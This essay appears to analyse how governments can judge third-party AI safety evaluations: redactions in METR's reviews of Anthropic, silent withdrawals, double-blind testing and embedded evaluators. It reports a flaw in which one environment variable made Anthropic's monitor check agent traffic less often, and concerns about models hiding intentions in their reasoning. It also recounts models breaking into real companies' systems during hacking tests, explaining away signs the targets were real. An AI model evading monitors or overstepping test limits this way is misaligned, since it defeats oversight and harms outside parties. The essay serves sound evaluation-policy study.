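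The companies had more control before METR wrote the public version, when each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these redactions. Readers therefore see somewhat less support for METR's conclusions than METR had, and often can't tell where support is missing.

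Each company could also leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the disclosure of its non-public information. A company could therefore read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started and left.

METR offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions partly because it needs good relations with developers, a need the Hugging Face report also acknowledged. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

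Any careful editor would cut a claim that was both weak and beside the point. But if METR cut unflattering claims of this kind and kept flattering ones, the report could favour the companies even though every sentence in it was true. The lack of comparisons is probably a bigger loss for governments. A regulator with few staff would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, so it could start there. It might find this in the private reports, but it would need the companies' consent or a legal power to get them.

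A reader commenting on METR's post argued that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation. The silent exit is consistent with this, since METR had to offer it to get the companies to take part without a fixed template. But METR evidently had some bargaining power, because the companies gave up approval of the final text, which some of them had previously had.

METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. Readers would notice if one of the original four participants were missing from the second report, but a new participant could still withdraw without anyone noticing.

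### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a different arrangement, Anthropic makes its case in a risk report, and METR reads non-public material behind the report before publishing an opinion on it. The public can then read the view of an outsider who has seen at least some of what Anthropic withheld.

The first of these reviews appeared in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Anthropic gave METR the report both with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used four criteria:

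- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much of it.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any redaction affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the removed material about capability differences between its models, and Anthropic added some detail to the public version.

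In March 2026, METR applied the same criteria to a report on Claude Opus 4.6 with five redacted passages. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside, but concluded that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

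A government could use these criteria for any redacted evaluation. Materiality is the most important, since a developer can remove the decisive fact by deleting one line, or delete several pages without affecting the conclusion. A government should apply it where the reviewer agrees with the developer as well as where they disagree, because readers can't check an agreement that depends on a redacted fact.

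Access to non-public material also lets a reviewer find errors that the public would miss. In 2025, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained its model in ways that might have taught it to hide bad intentions in its visible reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do this was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

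METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) contains another example. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that five had initially answered differently, that Anthropic had followed up with them, and that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary. The lowest estimate an employee could choose was "less than 50%", so even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low.

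*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private wording of Anthropic's August 2026 report differed. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A government that had only the public wording could easily have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was.

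Anthropic also chose which claims to make and which evidence to offer for them, which limits what a reviewer in METR's position can establish. METR can criticise that choice, and in May it objected that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research without considering whether partial automation could also be dangerous. But in both spring reviews, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out information that Anthropic had shared only in private. The four criteria cover only material that Anthropic wrote and then struck out, so they don't apply to information it never put in the report.

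METR also could not confirm everything Anthropic told it. In 2025, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model and published the list, but could not publish the answers. It had hoped to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication.

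In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was reassured partly by its own tests and partly by months of public use in which nobody had reported the model automating a major field of research. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so it can't help a government decide whether a new model is safe to release.

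In October 2026, METR published another review, of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. All five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 therefore accepted that the risk was low. Anthropic had a veto over at least two of them, so readers can't rule out that it would have blocked a more alarming verdict. But in May it let METR publish severe criticism of its evidence, which suggests that it wasn't using the veto to avoid embarrassment.

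Revisions can also hide problems. METR's draft review in 2025 listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in between. In March 2026, METR published reviews of both the original and the revised report, and recommended that readers use the review of the original (METR, 2026). This practice is also better for governments, because most of a developer's documents never go through such a review, and the original version is a better guide to their quality than the corrected one.

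### A narrower right and a larger loss

The formal strength of Anthropic's control did not predict how much it removed from METR's texts.

| METR's publication | Anthropic's power over the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Review before publication, informally understood as a check for leaks | No changes |
| March 2026 review | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
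| May 2026 review | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| November 2026 study of acceleration | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The most likely explanation is that the subjects differed. The earlier reviews were mainly about whether Anthropic had shown its models to be safe, while the November study was about what was making Anthropic's research faster, which competitors would want to know. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish added that publishing this information might show other developers how to move faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

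This is a reasonable concern, but it leaves readers with little to check. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and members of its team disagreed. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. No independent expert outside METR could read that evidence, although a second reader is most helpful when evidence is ambiguous.

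Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors might welcome faster progress or worry about the regulation it could bring, so it isn't obvious which findings the company would have wanted to hide. But without seeing the redacted passages, a reader can't tell whether they contain only trade secrets.

### AVERI's test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google announced a test that protected the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, ran the test in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training, from AVERI. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first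 double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's government evaluator then ran a separate test with its own questions.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI took no payment and that it alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report. Neither party published a safety score for the model.

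The technical protection had some gaps. Google had not been able to rebuild the whole model from open-source components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what had run in the enclave. Evaluators normally have to reveal their questions to the developer in order to ask them, and the test still solved much of that problem.

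It did not solve the problem of publication. Leakage is a good reason to hide test questions, because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability they measure. It is a much weaker reason to hide an overall score, because nobody could reconstruct the questions from it. The score may have been left out for an innocent reason, since the aim was to try out the method and the model was a small one from the previous year. But a government reading the published material learns only that such a test is possible, and nothing about how safe the model is.

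Before the test begins, both parties approve the code and agree who will receive the result. The procedure could easily serve governments better if the parties named a government evaluator as a recipient. The evaluator would get the result at the same time as the others, and a developer that disliked the score could no longer keep it from the government.

### When a report never appears

A developer can also withhold findings by ending an evaluation before there is a report. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious problem, and that developers withdraw from half of the evaluations of those models and from 5% of the others. Of 1,000 evaluations, the outcomes would be as follows:

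| Evaluations | Models with a serious problem | Other models | Share with a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Published | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Withdrawn | 50 | 45 | 53% |

Even if every published report in this example were honest, someone who counted them would conclude that serious problems were about half as common as they are. More than half of the withdrawn evaluations concern a dangerous model, so they would be the best place to look for such models.

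But this works only if the reader knows that an evaluation began. Suppose another 1,000 models were never evaluated, and 10% of them also have a serious problem. Without a list of the evaluations that started, a reader can't tell the 95 withdrawn cases from the 1,000 unevaluated ones. The chance of a serious problem in a model with no report is then about 14%, only slightly higher than the 10% for models in general. With a list, the government could investigate the 95 first.

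Developers can create a similar distortion by testing many versions and publishing the best result. MINT Research cites a finding that Meta tested 27 private model variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true score. A government that saw only that score would overestimate the model, even if the leaderboard had measured every variant fairly.

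Registering each evaluation at the start would remedy both problems. An entry could name the developer, the evaluator, the model version, the subject of the test and the report's due date. At the end, the evaluator would add either the report or the reason there wasn't one. Anthropic informally allowed some of this disclosure by letting METR mention its reviews in progress, but that depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

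Withdrawals can have innocent causes, such as a cancelled model or a shortage of staff. If developers withdrew from 25% of the evaluations of sound models instead of 5%, only 18% of withdrawals would involve a model with a serious problem. A government should therefore treat a withdrawal as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of danger. After a few years of entries, it would have a better idea of how common innocent withdrawals are.

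Developers would object that a public register could reveal models they had not announced. They could register these models confidentially with the government, which would publish the entry when the model came out or after a fixed period. If registration were required only after a contract was signed, a developer could let an evaluator try the model informally and sign only if the results looked good. Requiring registration when the evaluator first gets access to the model would prevent this. If the register were voluntary, developers could still avoid evaluation altogether, and some might do so if they thought a withdrawal would look worse than no evaluation.

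### Giving the government the full report

Developers and evaluators have three main reasons for confidentiality: to keep instructions for defeating safeguards from criminals, to keep training methods from competitors, and to keep test questions away from the developer's training staff and out of its training data. None of these normally requires withholding the report from a government evaluator with adequate security.

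Under tiered reporting, the government receives the full text, and the public receives a redacted version that states what kind of information is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. For METR's November study, this would have allowed government specialists to read the evidence behind the estimate of a doubling and judge which interpretation was best. They could also have applied METR's four criteria to the redactions and said publicly whether the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted text.

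The evaluator should send the report directly to the government and the developer at the same time. Otherwise, the developer could negotiate changes before the government saw the report, and even an unredacted copy might not match what the evaluator originally wrote.

Tiered reporting can restore only what the evaluator wrote down. The unflattering claims that METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report might appear in a private report or an early draft, or nowhere. A government could ask the evaluator for a separate memorandum of concerns too weak or marginal to publish. Officials would have to treat it with caution, because METR rightly left out some claims that it couldn't defend well. If a developer quietly withdraws from an evaluation, officials have even less to read, so the evaluator would need a duty to hand over its notes.

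If every detail went automatically to a regulator that could punish developers, they might show evaluators less. Anthropic gave METR data on unreleased models and interviews with its researchers for the November study, and it might not have done so under such a rule. A government could reduce this risk by promising not to use the reports for some kinds of enforcement, but then it might learn of a serious violation and be unable to act. A legal right of access would be more reliable, because developers could no longer bargain by withholding information.

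Leaks are another risk. Each additional copy of a report is another that could be stolen, and officials with access to several developers' secrets may later take jobs at one of them. Officials could read the most sensitive passages on the evaluator's or developer's premises instead of keeping copies, though this would make it harder to compare reports.

The public would also still have to trust somebody's judgement. Having a government's as well as METR's is better than having METR's alone, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow may prefer a reassuring public version too. Putting an expiry date on redactions would help. Details of how a company trained a model in 2026 will probably be much less useful to competitors in 2028, and OpenAI's two-year limit on some of its confidentiality terms reflects much the same idea. If a government required developers, after two years, to either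 justify each redaction again or publish the passage, outsiders could eventually check the evaluator's conclusions and the government's assurance that the redactions had been reasonable.

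## Are evaluators who work inside the company more independent, or less?

Most commissioned evaluators send prompts to a model from outside the company and study its responses. An embedded evaluator, who usually works in the developer's offices, can also examine the systems in which the company runs its own AI agents, read internal documents and question the staff who wrote them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some risks are very hard to assess unless evaluators work inside the company. Its best example comes from METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on, made Anthropic's software misclassify traffic from the company's own agents, and the monitoring system then became much less likely to check that traffic.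 METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the released model through an API could have worked for months without finding it.

Working on site can also protect the developer's secrets, since the evaluators don't need credentials that thieves could steal over the internet. After an incident, a team that already has contracts and accounts can start immediately. METR and Redwood Research needed three visits to OpenAI to get a fairly complete set of transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, and a resident team might have known sooner what was missing.

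An evaluator working inside the company will usually know more than an outside one, but that does not mean it is as free to reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic defends its approach by comparing it to banking. Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. Anthropic concedes the parallel isn't perfect, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

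The main weakness of the comparison with bank examiners is that examiners work for the state. The bank doesn't invite them, choose them or pay them as a client would, and their agency has legal powers to demand records and order changes. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. If a manager refuses to hand over a document, METR can complain, publicly if necessary, but can't compel anyone to produce it.

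Bank examiners report to their agency, mostly in confidence, while METR publishes its conclusions. The public may therefore learn more from METR than from a bank examiner, but a government with no other right to the full text learns less, because it reads the same redacted report as everyone else.

Working in the company's building does not by itself make evaluators less independent. Bank inspectors also work on site, but under rules that their own agency sets. As Charnock and colleagues note, the European Central Bank requires an inspected bank to provide secured offices, a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems.

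US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule to support a waiting period before an embedded evaluator may join one of the developer's competitors. But a ban on joining a competitor protects the developer's secrets, whereas the bank rule deters examiners from going easy on a future employer. A contract could easily restrict evaluators from joining competitors but not from joining the developer itself, so a government should look for both restrictions.

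### September: the pledges and the first partner

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. That is a weaker commitment than Amodei's or Altman's.

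Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, which Accenture had bought earlier that year, would lead the work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The choice of Accenture is awkward because Anthropic pays it directly for this first phase and the two companies also do other business together. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence from the company being evaluated as one condition for a good evaluator. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but a new evaluation unit within Accenture, whose staff would write the reports, might not be.

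The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than eight times what METR would have annually if it spread its recent $71 million in commitments over three years. The field needs the money, but if one developer became its largest funder, it would influence which evaluators grew and what they learned to test, even if it never asked anyone to change a report. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and Faculty could help build that trust by publishing its contract.

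Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The companies had already promised the first two conditions in general terms, so the letter was most useful as a standard for checking the contracts.

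### October: what the companies asked for

In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks said in a Reuters story, carried by The Indian Express, that the companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

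Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. The reply therefore confirms the story for new firms.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had also seen an existing contract that let a company stop an evaluator from including confidential information in a report. How much control such terms give a company depends on how broadly the contract defines "confidential". If every result counts as confidential, as in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, a right to redact can be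 nearly as strong as a right of approval.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to a Reuters source. Reuters published its story the following week, so its publicity can't explain the progress. Amodei's public promise may have helped, because an evaluator could quote it in negotiations. METR is also hard to replace, and a less prominent evaluator might have got less from the same promise.

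### The terms for METR

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Clubic, Infobae and Reuters together give these terms:

- **Access.** Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.
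- **Exclusions.** The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, meaning their internal design. Anthropic says that it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment.
- **Publication.** METR may publish its views on Anthropic's level of risk, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto.
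- **Redactions.** Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance.
- **Objections.** METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.
- **Confidentiality.** Binding agreements cover the team. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work.

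These are much better publication terms than METR had in the spring, when Anthropic could veto its reviews. They also make it harder to use redactions to hide an embarrassing finding, since METR could tell readers that a cut was unjustified.

The exclusion of architecture could matter because developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, this monitoring would weaken, and an evaluator might not notice without knowing about the design. Anthropic may well share that information in such a case, but it decides which cases are important enough.

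Narrow categories can also cover a lot of evidence. Anthropic's examples of commercially sensitive information are details about computing power and training, which is the kind of information someone needs to judge how fast AI is speeding up research. Redaction removed most of the best evidence from METR's November study of acceleration. Sam McCandlish wrote that the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it does not test the October terms, but it does suggest which subjects will cause arguments. In Reuters's later version of the story, METR promised that the embedded team's report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work.

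Anthropic's other partners get less. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Newer partners start in a lower tier while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio, which is in the first tier, more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

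SecureBio is now assessing Anthropic, which will soon decide whether to promote SecureBio and must give permission before the assessment can be published. Even if Anthropic cares only about security and competence, SecureBio could worry that a harsh review would hurt its chances of promotion. Anthropic's caution with a newcomer is reasonable, particularly on biological weapons, but it could reduce the pressure by letting another body decide on promotion, or by publishing the criteria in advance and excluding the review's conclusions from them.

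OpenAI's arrangements are more limited so far: three weeks for METR and Redwood in October, and four months for Apollo Research, with OpenAI choosing whom Apollo may interview. Altman's pledge matched Amodei's in general terms, so a government that relied on the pledges alone would miss the difference between the two contracts.

### What closeness costs

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months will get to know them, and will probably come to like some of them and understand why a deadline slipped or a safeguard went in late. This helps the evaluators interpret the evidence, but it also makes a severe judgement more uncomfortable to write. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, participants favoured their clients even without having shared an office with them.

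One remedy is to have a colleague who doesn't know the company's staff read the evidence and challenge the draft. METR's confidentiality wall makes this difficult. It protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also limits colleagues outside the team to the published text, even though they are best placed to notice whether the team has become too sympathetic. Anthropic could clear one or two senior METR researchers from outside the team to read the full file.

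Rotating the evaluators would also limit personal ties, but some knowledge would be lost. A person who has spent six months learning how Anthropic's monitoring works is more useful than a replacement in the first week. Replacing two of the six evaluators every few months would retain most of that knowledge.

Another concern is that the company controls the workspace. An evaluator who uses company laptops and messaging may leave a record of every file opened and every employee contacted. Developers have good security reasons to keep such logs, but a manager who could read them would know what the evaluators suspected before they had finished investigating, and might work out who had tipped them off. Having employees watch the team, which the companies discussed in October, would discourage candour more than logs would. The contract could allow only a security team to open the logs, and only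 when it suspects a leak.

Employees' willingness to talk is probably the main thing embedded evaluators gain that documents can't provide. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell on-site evaluators more in informal conversation than they would through official channels, including concerns they haven't raised with management. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees could discourage this. Two of them linked the dismissals to their contacts with evaluators, OpenAI denied the connection, and outsiders can't tell from those statements who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee with a mortgage and unsold shares may decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk. The private interviews that METR proposed would help, but they don't protect an employee who can be identified because nobody else could have known a particular fact. That employee needs a rule against retaliation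 that someone outside the company can enforce.

Restrictions on working for competitors would reduce independence in a different way. If the limit applied to individuals, METR could still send separate teams to different companies. If it applied to organisations, an evaluator would depend on a single developer for all its embedded work. It would also be unable to compare that developer with others. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on access to four companies, and an evaluator who has seen four monitoring systems can recognise a weak one more easily than someone who has seen only one.

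Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Outside evaluators face this pressure too, because they could lose early access to the next model, but an embedded team could also lose its desks, accounts and contacts.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics argue that METR isn't really independent of Anthropic. According to Clubic, they point to Anthropic's links with the AI safety movement, from which METR emerged. That background doesn't obviously make METR lenient. METR severely criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and people who worry about catastrophe have a reason to look hard for problems. The greater danger is that the two organisations share assumptions and overlook the same risks. A second embedded team from a different background, such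 as aviation safety or bank supervision, would reduce that danger more than another rule on conflicts of interest.

### Safeguards in the contract

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that the parties should agree before the work starts. Some protect the developer and others protect the evaluator.

| Threat | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Evaluators leak secrets | Company-managed devices, activity logs, supervision, and screening of material that leaves the building |
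| Evaluators overhear unrelated work | Physical separation from operations outside the assessment |
| Evaluators take knowledge to a competitor | Vetting and a waiting period before they may join one |
| A court orders disclosure of an evaluator's records | Notice to the developer and a request for confidential treatment |
| The developer withholds evidence | Access equal to that of comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal |
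| The developer removes unwelcome findings | Editorial control for the evaluator, a narrow right of redaction, and a statement of whether redactions affect the conclusions |
| The developer ignores the findings | A named senior employee who must respond, escalation to the board or another oversight body, and a public follow-up report |

The first two safeguards work partly by keeping evaluators away from things they weren't looking for. Yet Charnock and colleagues also hope that embedded teams will uncover problems nobody had thought to ask about, which a team with an escort and a partition is less likely to do. How strict the separation should be depends on the subject. Strict separation makes sense around the model's weights, but much less sense around the staff who handle incident reports.

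Requiring developers to give reasons when they refuse an evaluator's request is one of the most useful proposals for a government. A list of requests, refusals and reasons would show officials the limits of the evaluator's knowledge without revealing any secrets. Publishing the list would also put some pressure on the developer, because readers might find a refusal strange even if it seemed routine in an email.

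Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could reassure nervous developers by letting them withdraw before publication. This would weaken the paper's other proposals. A developer that could leave after seeing the draft could suppress the whole report, so keeping its right to redact narrow would hardly matter. A safer clause would let the developer end future access but leave the evaluator free to publish what it had already found.

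Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also recommend that evaluators take serious concerns to the company's oversight bodies first, and to a government only if those bodies fail to act. This gives the company a chance to fix problems quickly, but a government evaluator would be among the last to hear about an urgent one. A government planning to rely on embedded evaluators would want a direct channel for emergencies.

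### Can six people cover a company of thousands?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the access but expected the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has some interest in thorough audits, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

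METR's earlier work gives a rough idea of what six people can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic for the November study and held about 15 interviews. At that rate, six people could hold about 43 interviews in a quarter, alongside a similar amount of data analysis. In a company of 3,000, that would be about one interview for every 70 employees.

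Finding particular flaws takes less time. In March, a single METR employee carried out an exercise that lasted three weeks. At that rate, six people who did nothing else could complete 26 in a quarter. The real number would be much lower, because they would also have to read documents, write reports and argue about redactions.

Whether this is enough depends on what a reader wants to conclude. Suppose a company has 50 internal systems, three of which have a serious flaw, and the team examines 15 at random and catches every flaw in those 15. It has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the flaws but only about a 2% chance of finding all three. A team of six is therefore quite likely to find an important problem but very unlikely to be able to rule out others.

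The team can improve those odds by starting with the systems where a failure would do the most harm, and employees can tell it where to look. It should choose some systems at short notice, because Anthropic could tidy them up if it knew they were next. Working in the building makes this easy. The team could also use AI to read the documents, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but if it used Claude, it would depend on Anthropic's product to help assess Anthropic.

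The public report should list the systems the team examined and, where security allows, those it didn't. A government could then send its own staff to examine the remaining systems, or ask Anthropic why six evaluators were still enough after it doubled the number of agents they had to watch.

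## Can an impartial evaluation still be wrong?

An evaluator with no stake in the result can still run a bad test. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure and its result holds outside the test. A government that checked only for conflicts of interest would miss an invalid test.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. It has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reached the open internet from Irregular's tests and got into the systems of real companies. The connection was open, so the models didn't need to defeat any barrier.

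Irregular and Anthropic both contributed to the failure. Irregular built the environment and gave one fictional target a name that turned out to match a real website. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says both sides could have checked the connection beforehand or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

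Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of the incidents, which happened in April. In late July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents across six runs. The two affected companies it reached hadn't noticed anything either. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

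Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and a random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of the runs. A government that repeated or reread a random sample of 59 runs would probably have found a scoring error affecting 5% of runs, but would have had only about one chance in 400 of including any of these six.

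The six runs would hardly change an average score. The open connection could matter more, because a model that found it could look up help that the test was supposed to deny it. A score reported as offline ability would then be too high. Neither Anthropic's account nor Irregular's includes an estimate of this effect.

Anthropic's interpretation of its models' behaviour also changed. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure of the model to act as its developer intends). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: the models explained away signs that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A government that had finished its review in early August would have kept the milder interpretation.

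### Who told whom

The four developers learned of the incidents in the same month, probably within about a week of each other, but the public learned of them over the course of seven weeks.

| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | From Irregular | By early August, from Meta |
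| Google | Says it detected the incidents in July | 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report |

Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Google may have started looking only after that warning. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google's model, Gemini, did stop on its own in all three cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. But Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google also said it had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures, so it evidently thought the test needed fixing, even if it saw no problem with the model.

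Google's silence also mattered beyond Gemini. All four developers were using Irregular's environments, so a fault there could affect results in several system cards at once. A government comparing those cards might have treated them as four independent pieces of evidence.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says the company had waited for public comments from all relevant customers. Google had not commented by then, so either Irregular didn't count Google as relevant or the statement was wrong. The post also says that Irregular often has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced ones, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular has 35 people, who can't read much of the output in three days.

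The post doesn't say how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that the post gives three different explanations for the clash of names: human oversight, the obscurity of the real site, and the continual appearance of new domains. One of Irregular's remedies, rechecking names before each run, would directly address only the last. Woodward's broader complaint was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". This is a serious problem for a government, which would need dates, counts and logs to judge whether Irregular's earlier results were still usable.

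### Who checks the evaluator?

An auditor who relies on a company's expert has to assess the expert's competence. In this case the developer did most of the checking, and mostly afterwards. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices. It now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

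- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision before the real test begins.
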